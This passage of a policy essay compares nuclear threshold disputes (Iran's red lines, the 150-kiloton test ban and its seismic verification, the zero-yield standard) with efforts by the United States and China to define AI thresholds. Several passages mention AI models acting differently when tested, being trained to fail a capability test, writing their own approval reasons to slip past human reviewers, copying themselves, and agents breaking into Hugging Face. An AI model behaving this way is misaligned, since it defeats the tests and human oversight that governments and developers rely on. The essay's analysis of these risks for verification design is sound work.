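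An interim deal in November 2013 replaced that tacit restraint, and Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent fell from about 196 kilograms to 161 by February 2014 (The Iran Primer, 2014). The 2015 nuclear agreement set much tighter limits on enrichment. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, opposed it because it left Iran with an enrichment industry, so it settled the matter between the United States and Iran but not between the United States and Israel. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 percent.

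### How the dispute reached the strikes of June 2025

According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), by October 2023 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. The article calls Iran a "threshold state" but concedes that there is no agreed definition of the threshold. In 2012, Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran before it came within a few months or weeks of having that much uranium. Iran had therefore crossed his line at least 20 months before Israel bombed its nuclear plants.

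Iranian officials tried to use Iran's position to deter an attack. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said that Iran did not lack the capability to build nuclear weapons and had achieved deterrence without them. A month later his predecessor compared a bomb to a car and implied that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine. These remarks were almost reassuring by the standard of Obama's old line, because both men described parts that Iran had not assembled, but by the standard of Netanyahu's line they came close to admitting that Iran had crossed it.

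In October 2024, as Iran waited for Israel to retaliate for a missile attack, the head of the agency was asked whether Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He listed the steps, including a vote in parliament and a 90-day period for negotiation. His answer gave some idea of how far Iran was from legally leaving the treaty, but Israeli planners cared about its technical progress toward a weapon, in uranium, explosives and metallurgy.

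In 2024 American and Israeli intelligence found Iranian scientists doing computer modeling, explosives work and research on metals that could help them build a weapon. By July the American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but American officials still did not think Iran had decided to build a weapon. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the two countries' assessments relied on shared intelligence and attributes the differences between them to doctrine, assumptions and tolerance for risk.

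Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, saying it had evidence that Iran had reached a "point of no return" (The Economist, *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*). Netanyahu warned that Iran could have a weapon within a year, or within a few months (The Cipher Brief, *The Intelligence Behind the Strike*). American intelligence had estimated that Iran was up to three years away (Lillis and Cohen, 2025, *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*).

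These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they have different endpoints. The American figure was the time needed to produce a weapon and deliver it to a chosen target. The Arms Control Association, which favors negotiated limits, estimates that before the strikes Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and could probably have built warheads within six months. An official could therefore have truthfully said that Iran was a week, six months or three years away, depending on the endpoint.

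### Rival explanations for the attack

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* calls the expanded weapons research a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. If so, Israel acted over Iran's work on the "fuse", which Netanyahu had rejected as a basis for a red line in 2012 because it was too hard to detect. Either his danger point had moved since then, or he had always had more than one. However, Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, finds that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. The head of the IAEA said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

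Opportunity is a strong rival explanation. By the end of 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most capable ally, and destroyed Iran's best air defenses, leaving the country what one American official called "essentially naked." Israel had also become more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. These changes explain the timing better than the 2012 line does.

FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a study of the air campaign, lists Iran's missiles alongside its nuclear program as a reason for the operation. Talks between Washington and Tehran may also have influenced the timing, since Israel struck shortly before their sixth round. Davenport suspects that Netanyahu wanted to draw in the United States, whose bombs could reach underground plants that Israel's could not.

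These explanations are compatible. The difference between the allies' red lines helps explain why Israel was ready to attack while American intelligence agencies thought there were still years left to act. It does not explain why Israel chose June 2025, or why the United States joined in on June 21 even though its own agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Four days later President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said that "enrichment is the redline", an earlier line than the one Netanyahu had drawn in 2012. Iran had spent years learning what one American administration would tolerate, but a later administration had different demands.

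Iran's own red lines were no clearer. Its officials variously threatened to reconsider whether to build a bomb if Israel attacked Iranian soil, endangered nuclear sites or threatened the state's existence. Israel had crossed most of these lines by early 2025, but Iran had not built a bomb.

### What remains of the evidence

The strikes also weakened the evidence that everyone had been using. *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the day Israel attacked. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. The United States and Israel began another campaign on February 28, 2026, and the Arms Control Association expected Iran to keep the knowledge and ability to build a weapon.

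In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let the agency inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). On November 19, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The allies, who disagreed in 2013 about what 185.8 kilograms meant, now lack a reliable figure.

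### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on where the line was when they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It banned nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The number had no special scientific meaning. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that a limit as high as a megaton would have been hard to justify to the world, so the negotiators left the figure to the two leaders. He had expected a limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

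Designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations.

Within a decade, American officials were calling Soviet violations likely. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the agreement had come to symbolize the folly of signing before securing ironclad verification. The Senate had still not approved the treaty, although both countries had promised to respect the limit.

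American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from earthquake waves that had traveled thousands of kilometers. The waves give a magnitude, m, which rises with the logarithm of the yield, Y, in kilotons:

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The constant a depends on the rock. The hot upper mantle under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is on old, stable rock that transmits the waves much better, so an explosion there looks larger from far away. Realistic round values for a are 4.10 for Nevada and 4.45 for Kazakhstan.

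Suppose the Soviet Union conducted a legal test of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada constant would calculate (6.08 − 4.10)/0.75, or about 2.64, and infer a yield of roughly 440 kilotons, almost three times the actual yield.

American analysts tried to correct for this bias but disagreed about how large the correction should be. A constant of 4.30, for example, would put the same test at about 240 kilotons, still an apparent violation.

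Collecting more data from the same distance would not have helped much. Suppose random error alone could make a single estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Averaging the estimates from 16 tests of the same size would cut that error to a factor of about 1.2, but all 16 would share the same geological bias. Even with the bias removed, a country that always tested at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit about half the time.

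The treaty's protocol offered a partial remedy by requiring each state to describe the geology of its test sites and disclose the yields of some past tests, which the other could use to set the constant. But the two states would exchange this information only when they ratified the treaty, and American critics did not want to ratify until they could verify Soviet compliance.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

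The two governments broke this circle in 1988 by letting each other's scientists measure nuclear explosions up close, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans used a hydrodynamic method, in which scientists lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A stronger explosion drives the shock wave faster. Because the cable is only meters from the bomb, the hot mantle under Nevada doesn't affect the measurement. Scientists could then compare the result with distant seismic readings of the same explosion to check the constant directly.

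The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the experiment led to the treaty's ratification on December 11, 1990, under a new protocol that provided for special monitoring of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate had approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*.

That account slightly overstates the importance of the measurements. Many seismologists already thought the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, and much of the delay came from arguments inside the American government, where some officials opposed further restrictions on testing. Relations with Moscow were also far better by 1990. Still, the experiment removed the best technical objection, which was possible because both governments already agreed that the limit was a yield of 150 kilotons.

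### An explosion of zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty replaced the numerical limit with a prohibition, under which each state promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Negotiators never defined a nuclear explosion. The American side thought a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble, since governments would have had to argue over a list of permitted experiments and could then have looked for loopholes in it.

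Negotiators of the nuclear test ban had to decide how small an explosion the ban would cover. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a struggle over this question that began in 1994. France and Britain wanted to allow small tests of weapon safety but gave up the idea, and in 1995 France and the United States committed to "zero yield".

The nuclear powers regard subcritical experiments as legal under the zero-yield standard, even though some atoms split in them. Chemical explosives compress plutonium, but each fission (the splitting of an atom) causes fewer than one more on average, so the reaction dies out. If the average is 0.9, each initial fission leads to about ten in total. In a supercritical experiment, the average is above one and the reaction grows. If the average is 1.1, a single fission leads to almost 14,000 in the hundredth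 generation alone. The standard prohibits supercritical experiments even if the reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosives.

This boundary is physically exact but very hard to see from outside. Experiments on either side of it involve a small chemical blast underground, and an inspector would need instruments close by to tell them apart. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), by a group of arms control specialists, describes very low-yield tests as nearly undetectable.

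### Accusations against Russia and China

In 2019 American officials said that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with the treaty. In February 2026 they accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor test site on June 22, 2020. According to VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75. The officials alleged that China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large cavity to muffle its seismic signal.

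The American estimate of its yield was ten tonnes, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. That is 1/15,000 of the old 150-kiloton limit. If a cavity had muffled the signal, say fifty-fold, the same reading could have come from a 500-tonne explosion. But even a precise yield would not show whether the ban had been broken, because the ban covers a ten-tonne nuclear explosion but not a chemical one of the same size.

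Available monitoring data do not conclusively show that the event was nuclear, according to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*. Russia and China deny testing, and China accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests (Newser's *US Says Nuclear Tests by China, Russia Compel It to Act* (2026)).

Neither Russia nor China has defended tiny nuclear explosions as legal, so these accusations are at least as much about what happened as about the treaty's scope. The missing definition still matters, because other governments can't be sure that a denial covers everything they would call an explosion. A Chinese statement that "we have not conducted a nuclear test" might mean that China has caused no supercritical reaction of any size, or only that it has not carried out a full weapon test. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium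 on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* proposes that experts from the three countries discuss their definitions, and that each country open its test sites to the others.

Doubt about other countries' behavior can also loosen a government's own standard. In October 2025 Trump suggested he would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said this meant responding to a prior standard, and told listeners to look to China or Russia for it. If the United States began very low-yield tests on that reasoning, it would be treating an unproven violation as permission to test. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* asks what Washington gained by accusing China just after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired.

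The treaty provides for on-site inspections only once it enters into force, which has not happened. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security think tank, describes the treaty as "in limbo".

Governments have started looking for substitutes. In September 2026 American officials were raising their suspicions of Chinese nuclear tests in quiet talks with China about its arsenal, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On September 30 the NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports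 that by October the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Such visits could do more than better seismometers if they let experts put instruments near an experiment, as the 1988 visits did.

### Why only one dispute ended

Better measurement ended the argument over 150 kilotons because the two sides disagreed mainly about measurement. It could not have reconciled Israel and the United States over Iran. They already had regular, detailed figures, and with more precise ones each ally would only have known more exactly how far Iran was from the line that ally had set. In the zero-yield dispute, a state would need access to its rival's test sites to know whether the rival had broken the rule, and so far no treaty gives it that access.

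The parties' interests prolonged all three disputes. American opponents of test limits had reason to keep doubting Soviet compliance. Israel had reason to prefer a line that its own air force could enforce. Suspicion of China helps an American official who wants to resume testing. Their technical arguments may still have been right, but these interests help explain why good evidence took years to change anyone's position.

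These disputes also lasted many years. Sixteen years passed between the signing of the 150-kiloton limit and its ratification. Israel and the United States argued about Iran for more than a decade, while Iran's enrichment plants grew slowly enough for inspectors to count the centrifuges. Governments that expect automated AI research to advance within months would have to settle such questions much faster.

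### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear thresholds rest on physical quantities. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 60 percent is the same in every country, and an inspector can weigh it. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. Even "zero yield" depends on whether a chain reaction grows or dies out. Nobody has a comparable unit for measuring how close an AI system is to doing research without people.

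Computing power is a physical quantity, but what a laboratory can do with it changes as algorithms improve. If uranium had worked the same way, with the amount of 20 percent enriched uranium needed for a bomb halving every six months, Netanyahu's line of about 240 kilograms would have had to fall to 60 within a year. Iran could then have crossed it without enriching any more uranium.

Calibration would also go out of date sooner for AI than it did for nuclear tests. The rock under Kazakhstan absorbs seismic waves in the same way from one test to the next, so one good experiment remained useful for every later test there. A joint examination of an AI model could be out of date after the next round of training. An AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas lowering a measuring cable beside a bomb does not change its yield.

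Israel and the United States both knew what a nuclear weapon was and roughly what it could do, but they disagreed about how many steps toward one they could safely allow. The United States and China would have to argue about the steps toward AGI without agreeing on what AGI is. Diplomats who take the 150-kiloton limit as a model for an AI threshold would therefore first need something both sides agreed to measure.

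## Can a common threshold definition be negotiated?

The United States and China now have a formal dialogue on AI but have not published a shared definition of AGI or superintelligence. Other groups have tried to set thresholds. Scientists from both countries have signed lists of things no AI should do, companies have set limits for their own models, and OpenAI and Microsoft bargained for years over the meaning of AGI because a lot of money depended on it. These attempts suggest that two rivals could agree more easily on a list of warning signs than on a single definition, and that they would have to negotiate the consequences as well as the wording.

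### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. To negotiate a threshold, each side would need technical experts who can explain what a test measures and political officials who know which result their government would refuse to tolerate.

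Trump and Xi agreed to a government-to-government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported. They met again in Washington in September. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump called superintelligence a big topic for the meeting but said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is".

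The two governments then published nearly identical accounts of their agreement, except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. But Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry, which had said only that it respected the American choice, suggested that the parties "seek consensus in light of how the process may evolve".

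The shared label, "super intelligence," appears only in the American record. This does little harm while Washington uses the term simply to mean AI. It would matter if the United States and China later agreed to restrict superintelligence, because each could read the word differently. The legal definition that Trump's executive order requires would bind American agencies but not Beijing.

The incident channel has a similar gap. At talks before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain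 Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to report a case like its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. If Beijing thought such cases had to be reported and learned of the next one from a newspaper, it might conclude that Washington was hiding something.

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could bring them closer to a common definition than the term "AGI" does, because two governments that used the same test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could at least compare their results.

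The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 did not produce a definition either. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes this to mean the definition of "minimum" in one place and apparently that of superintelligence in another, so the article is weak evidence of which definition the leaders skipped. The next day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". In Shenzhen he had also warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

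Bessent then gave the most specific account of any guardrail. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because an officer could count as involved by approving each strike or by approving the whole operation the day before.

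Washington has also limited how far the dialogue can go. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An agreement between only two countries might avoid those objections. But the United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Chinese negotiators could easily see an American proposal to limit computing power as an extension of those restrictions.

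### Red lines from scientists and companies

Scientists have found it easier to agree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and the West. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others signed a statement with five red lines. Under these, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, unduly seek power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers about whether they could do any of these things.

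Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the line on copying. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave two models the tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90 percent. Neither government treated this as an emergency, and they were probably right, because the models had copied themselves on request and on the researchers' own machines. The scientists who wrote the red line had worded it so that it could cover both this and an actual escape, so governments learned little about the danger from the news that it had been crossed.

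At a later meeting in Shanghai, in July 2025, the group called for red lines that states could verify, and proposed considering both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Considering both addresses the Fudan result but makes the red lines harder to check, because a model's tendencies may change when it detects a test.

Companies went further toward measurable thresholds. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Z.ai, promised to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company wrote its own thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research was an AI that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. Google DeepMind's was an AI that could replace any team of AI researchers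 at Google at a similar cost. OpenAI's higher threshold was either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold increase over 2024 in the speed of producing a new generation of models. A system could pass Anthropic's threshold years before it passed either of the others. A company can also rewrite its promise on its own, whereas a state that relaxed a negotiated threshold without the others' consent would be breaking an agreement.

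The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The call gave examples of possible lines, such as banning AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose and define them. Leaving this open helped attract many signatures, but states would disagree about which lines to choose and how to define them. The Trump administration also opposes such global rules.

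### The autonomous weapons talks

Diplomats have argued about the definition of an autonomous weapon since 2014, at talks in Geneva under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. The United States has used a broad definition since 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as some air defense systems already do.

In 2018 China proposed a far narrower description. The weapon had to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but few armies would want a weapon that fit this description, so the ban would have required China to give up almost nothing. The United States could use a broad definition because it opposed a ban.

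Each government chose its wording with the legal consequences in mind. By 2025 the chair's working text described a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks, which is close to the American version. Governments had made progress on wording but still disagreed about which of these weapons to prohibit.

Negotiators on AI could expect the same. Both governments would accept a broad definition of automated research if crossing that threshold required only a phone call, but if crossing it exposed a laboratory to attack, both would want a definition so narrow that their own programs could never meet it. It would therefore be unsafe to take a definition they had agreed on for phone calls and reuse it for threats of attack.

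### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI have bargained over the meaning of AGI with rights to technology at stake. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in OpenAI's charter. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to doubt the announcement.

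The companies later added a financial measure. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum that early investors could receive. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but the clause still left room for argument because the systems only had to be able to earn the money. The measure also had little to do with what AI could do in a laboratory.

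Publishing a clear definition of AGI can be risky. In June 2025, WIRED reported on an unreleased OpenAI paper that sorted AI into levels of general ability. Some people involved worried that publishing it would make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. Governments have the same reason to keep their criteria private while they negotiate.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI, would have the final decision on any declaration of AGI. Until the panel verified one, OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft. The agreement also made the definition less important, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. The companies did not publish the criteria the panel would use.

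OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue payments would now continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieved, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's license would still run to 2032. The companies had first relied on one side's judgment of whether AGI had been reached, then on a neutral panel's, and now relied largely on dates and sums of money.

The companies could do this because they were dividing money, and a date is enough for that. A state that fears a surprise attack gains nothing from an agreement that its rival's AI will count as dangerous in 2030. The companies also had courts to enforce their contract and wanted to keep doing business together. Even so, they found it easier to stop depending on the definition than to settle it. The United States and China have no court above them, and it is hard to think of experts both would trust to judge each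 other's secret programs.

### Which side would a line bind first?

A state gains if a limit stops its rival while its own program is still free to grow. Suppose state A has more computing power and state B has better robots. A limit on computing power would stop A in 6 months and B in 18, giving B 12 months to catch up. A limit on autonomous robots would stop B in 6 months and A in 14, giving A 8 months to catch up. Each state would reject the limit that would stop it first. They might accept both together, since the advantages partly cancel, and could adjust where each limit is set until neither gained much.

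Such a package would work only if both sides had a fair idea of when each limit would bind. Knowing very little might also help, because two states that could not tell which of them would reach a line first would have less reason to skew its definition. But Trump thinks America leads "by a lot", and negotiators who wait until the technology is clear enough to define will probably also know who is ahead.

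Governments depend on companies for much of this knowledge. An American delegation that proposed a test of automated research would have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI which tasks mattered, how their models performed, and which results were misleading. Those companies sell the systems being tested and compete with Chinese companies. They may also be reluctant to share what they know with their own government, let alone with Beijing. A Chinese delegation would have a similar problem with its own companies, although the Chinese state has more power to demand answers.

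Tests also become outdated faster than diplomats negotiate. METR's hardest tasks could barely measure Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and a treaty can take years to ratify. If negotiators chose today's hardest test, models might pass it before the agreement took effect. The governments would then have to call both countries' programs dangerous or ignore the agreement.

### The secrets behind a verifiable line

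Checking whether a state has crossed a threshold may reveal more than that state can safely disclose. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* when this problem prevents arms control. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy.

The harder it is to tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart, the more closely inspectors must look. No civilian vessel looks like a missile submarine, so a rival can count submarines from satellite photographs. If the same equipment serves both purposes, inspectors have to examine what people are doing with it. How widely the technology is used determines how much else they will see. Inspectors at an isolated weapons plant learn about that plant, but inspectors of a technology used across the whole country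 may also learn about its other weapons and its leading companies. Agreement is hardest when inspectors have to look closely at a technology that is widely used.

AI poses two problems for inspectors. Its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, because one data center may serve hospitals, banks and military planners, and the same model may write accounting software and search for flaws in a foreign power grid. Inspections could also expose sensitive information. To check whether people still direct a laboratory's research, inspectors would want to read its experiment logs, which are also among the best guides to copying its methods. Records of how a model finds software flaws might help the inspectors' government attack the systems the model was protecting.

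The two governments could still agree on a test that reports only whether a model has crossed the threshold, which would reveal less than reporting how far away it is. Both would then have to trust the machine that runs the test, the people who wrote the test, and the claim that the model being tested is its owner's strongest. Outsiders can check a limit on large data centers more easily, which is one reason some people prefer to set the threshold much earlier.

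### The case for an earlier line

MIRI thinks a red line at an intelligence recursion would come too late. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². By outside estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the proposed maximum.

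The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit is set far below the size of a modern data center so that a secret group with one small cluster would need a very long time to train a forbidden model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

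Such a low limit has a diplomatic advantage. Leading laboratories in both countries have already trained models above it, so it would stop both at once, and neither could continue for another year while its rival waited. It would also give inspectors a lot of time to respond to an illegal data center before anyone used it to automate research.

Kaplan's figures show that training methods keep improving, so the limit would not stay safe by itself. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years someone could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's researchers therefore also want to prohibit research that would make small training runs more dangerous. Such research is much harder to monitor than chips, since a mathematician can do some of it on paper. They admit that new methods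 could make their proposed agreement less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The main drawback of an early line is losing the benefits that more advanced AI might have provided. The draft would preserve access to current applications, but companies could not train better general models for medicine, science or business unless they found a way to do it under the limit. Suppose each year of further progress is worth 4 units to a state, and the early line stops progress five years before a later one would, so the state loses 20 units. If a disaster would make it lose 100, the early line is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 20 percentage points. MIRI's researchers think the danger is much greater than that. A leader who agreed with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive, and was not worried about losing control of AI, would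 see little benefit to offset the 20 lost units.

### Four possible drafts

Negotiators who wanted a threshold definition would have to choose between a capability test, a ban on an activity, a computing limit and a list of triggers. Here is a sample clause for each, with invented numbers:

1. **Capability test.** Neither state will develop an AI that can complete, without help, 80 percent of a secret set of 50 research tasks that would each take an expert a month.
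2. **Ban on an activity.** Neither state will let AI systems design and train their successors unless a person approves every experiment.
3. **Computing limit.** Neither state will allow a training run above 10²⁵ operations.
4. **List with scheduled revision.** A state will consult the other within 14 days if it passes any item on an agreed list. Experts from both countries will revise the list every six months.

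Chance would affect the results of the capability test. A model that could complete 75 percent of all such tasks would still have about a one in four chance of scoring 80 percent or more on 50 chosen at random. A model that could complete 85 percent would have about a one in eight chance of scoring below 80 percent. With 500 tasks, the first model would pass less than 1 percent of the time. But each task would take an expert a month, so attempting all 500 once would take nearly 42 years of expert work. The owner could also submit a weaker model, or train its best one to fail.

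A ban on unsupervised research by AI comes closest to addressing what many American laboratories and strategists fear, and it would not need a numerical threshold that is updated every year. But negotiators would struggle to define what counts as approving an experiment. A scientist who approved 1,000 experiments in an eight-hour day would spend less than 29 seconds on each. The negotiators could require a written reason for every approval, but an AI could write the reasons too, and outsiders would need access to the laboratory to detect this. The ban also would not cover a cyberweapon that people had designed themselves.

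A computing limit is the easiest of the four to write and to monitor. Governments have already put such limits into law, at different levels. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. Older export controls on computers show how a fixed limit goes out of date. In 1993 the United States defined a supercomputer for export purposes as a machine that could perform 195 million theoretical operations a second. Officials kept raising the limits as ordinary machines passed them, and by 2002 American firms could sell China computers almost a thousand times faster than the 1993 threshold without an individual license. For AI, a safe limit would have to keep falling instead, because better methods would let developers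 reach the same capability with less computing.

If the threshold were a list of signs, any one of which counted as crossing it, the two states would not have to agree on what they fear most. Beijing could add a sign that humans had lost control of an AI, Washington could add a sign that AI had replaced its developers, and both could include a very large training run. But each added sign would raise the chance of a false alarm. With four independent signs, each with a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm in a given year, there would be at least one false alarm in about 19 percent of years. That would be tolerable if a false alarm led to a meeting but not if it led to sabotage. Requiring all four signs before anyone acted would nearly eliminate false alarms, but if each sign caught 80 percent of dangerous programs, only 41 percent of those programs would set off all four.

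| Draft | Clarity | Can outsiders observe it? | Closeness to the danger | How well it would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | High once both accept the tasks | Only with access to the strongest model | Good for the abilities it covers | Poorly, because tasks leak and models improve |
| Ban on an activity | Moderate, because a person can approve without thinking | Only from inside the laboratory | Good if automated research is the danger | Well |
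| Computing limit | High | Partly, if large clusters are necessary | Weak | Poorly, unless the limit keeps falling |
| List with scheduled revision | Varies by trigger | Varies by trigger | Broadest coverage | Well, if both keep revising it |

The list seems the best of the four, but its revisions would be hard to negotiate too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added to its lists of controlled chemicals in November 2019, when they included the Novichok family of nerve agents, 20 months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. The delay was tolerable because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. A list of AI triggers could have a similar general clause, but the two governments would then have to judge each other's intentions, which they hoped a list would let them avoid.

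The rule for what happens when the two states disagree may matter more than the terms they first agree on. If any change needs both signatures, the state that benefits from an outdated limit can keep it by refusing to sign. The agreement could instead reduce the computing limit by two-thirds each year unless both states chose otherwise. A state close to the limit would then have to bargain to keep the limit unchanged, although it might leave the agreement instead.

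A modest common definition could begin with the incident channel that the two governments have already promised to set up, since they will have to decide what deserves an alert. They could agree, for example, to report any AI that copies itself outside its developer's control. Neither government would learn from this when the other might attack, but their officials would have at least one written threshold and could find out whether they interpret it the same way.

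## What could reassure a rival without a common definition?

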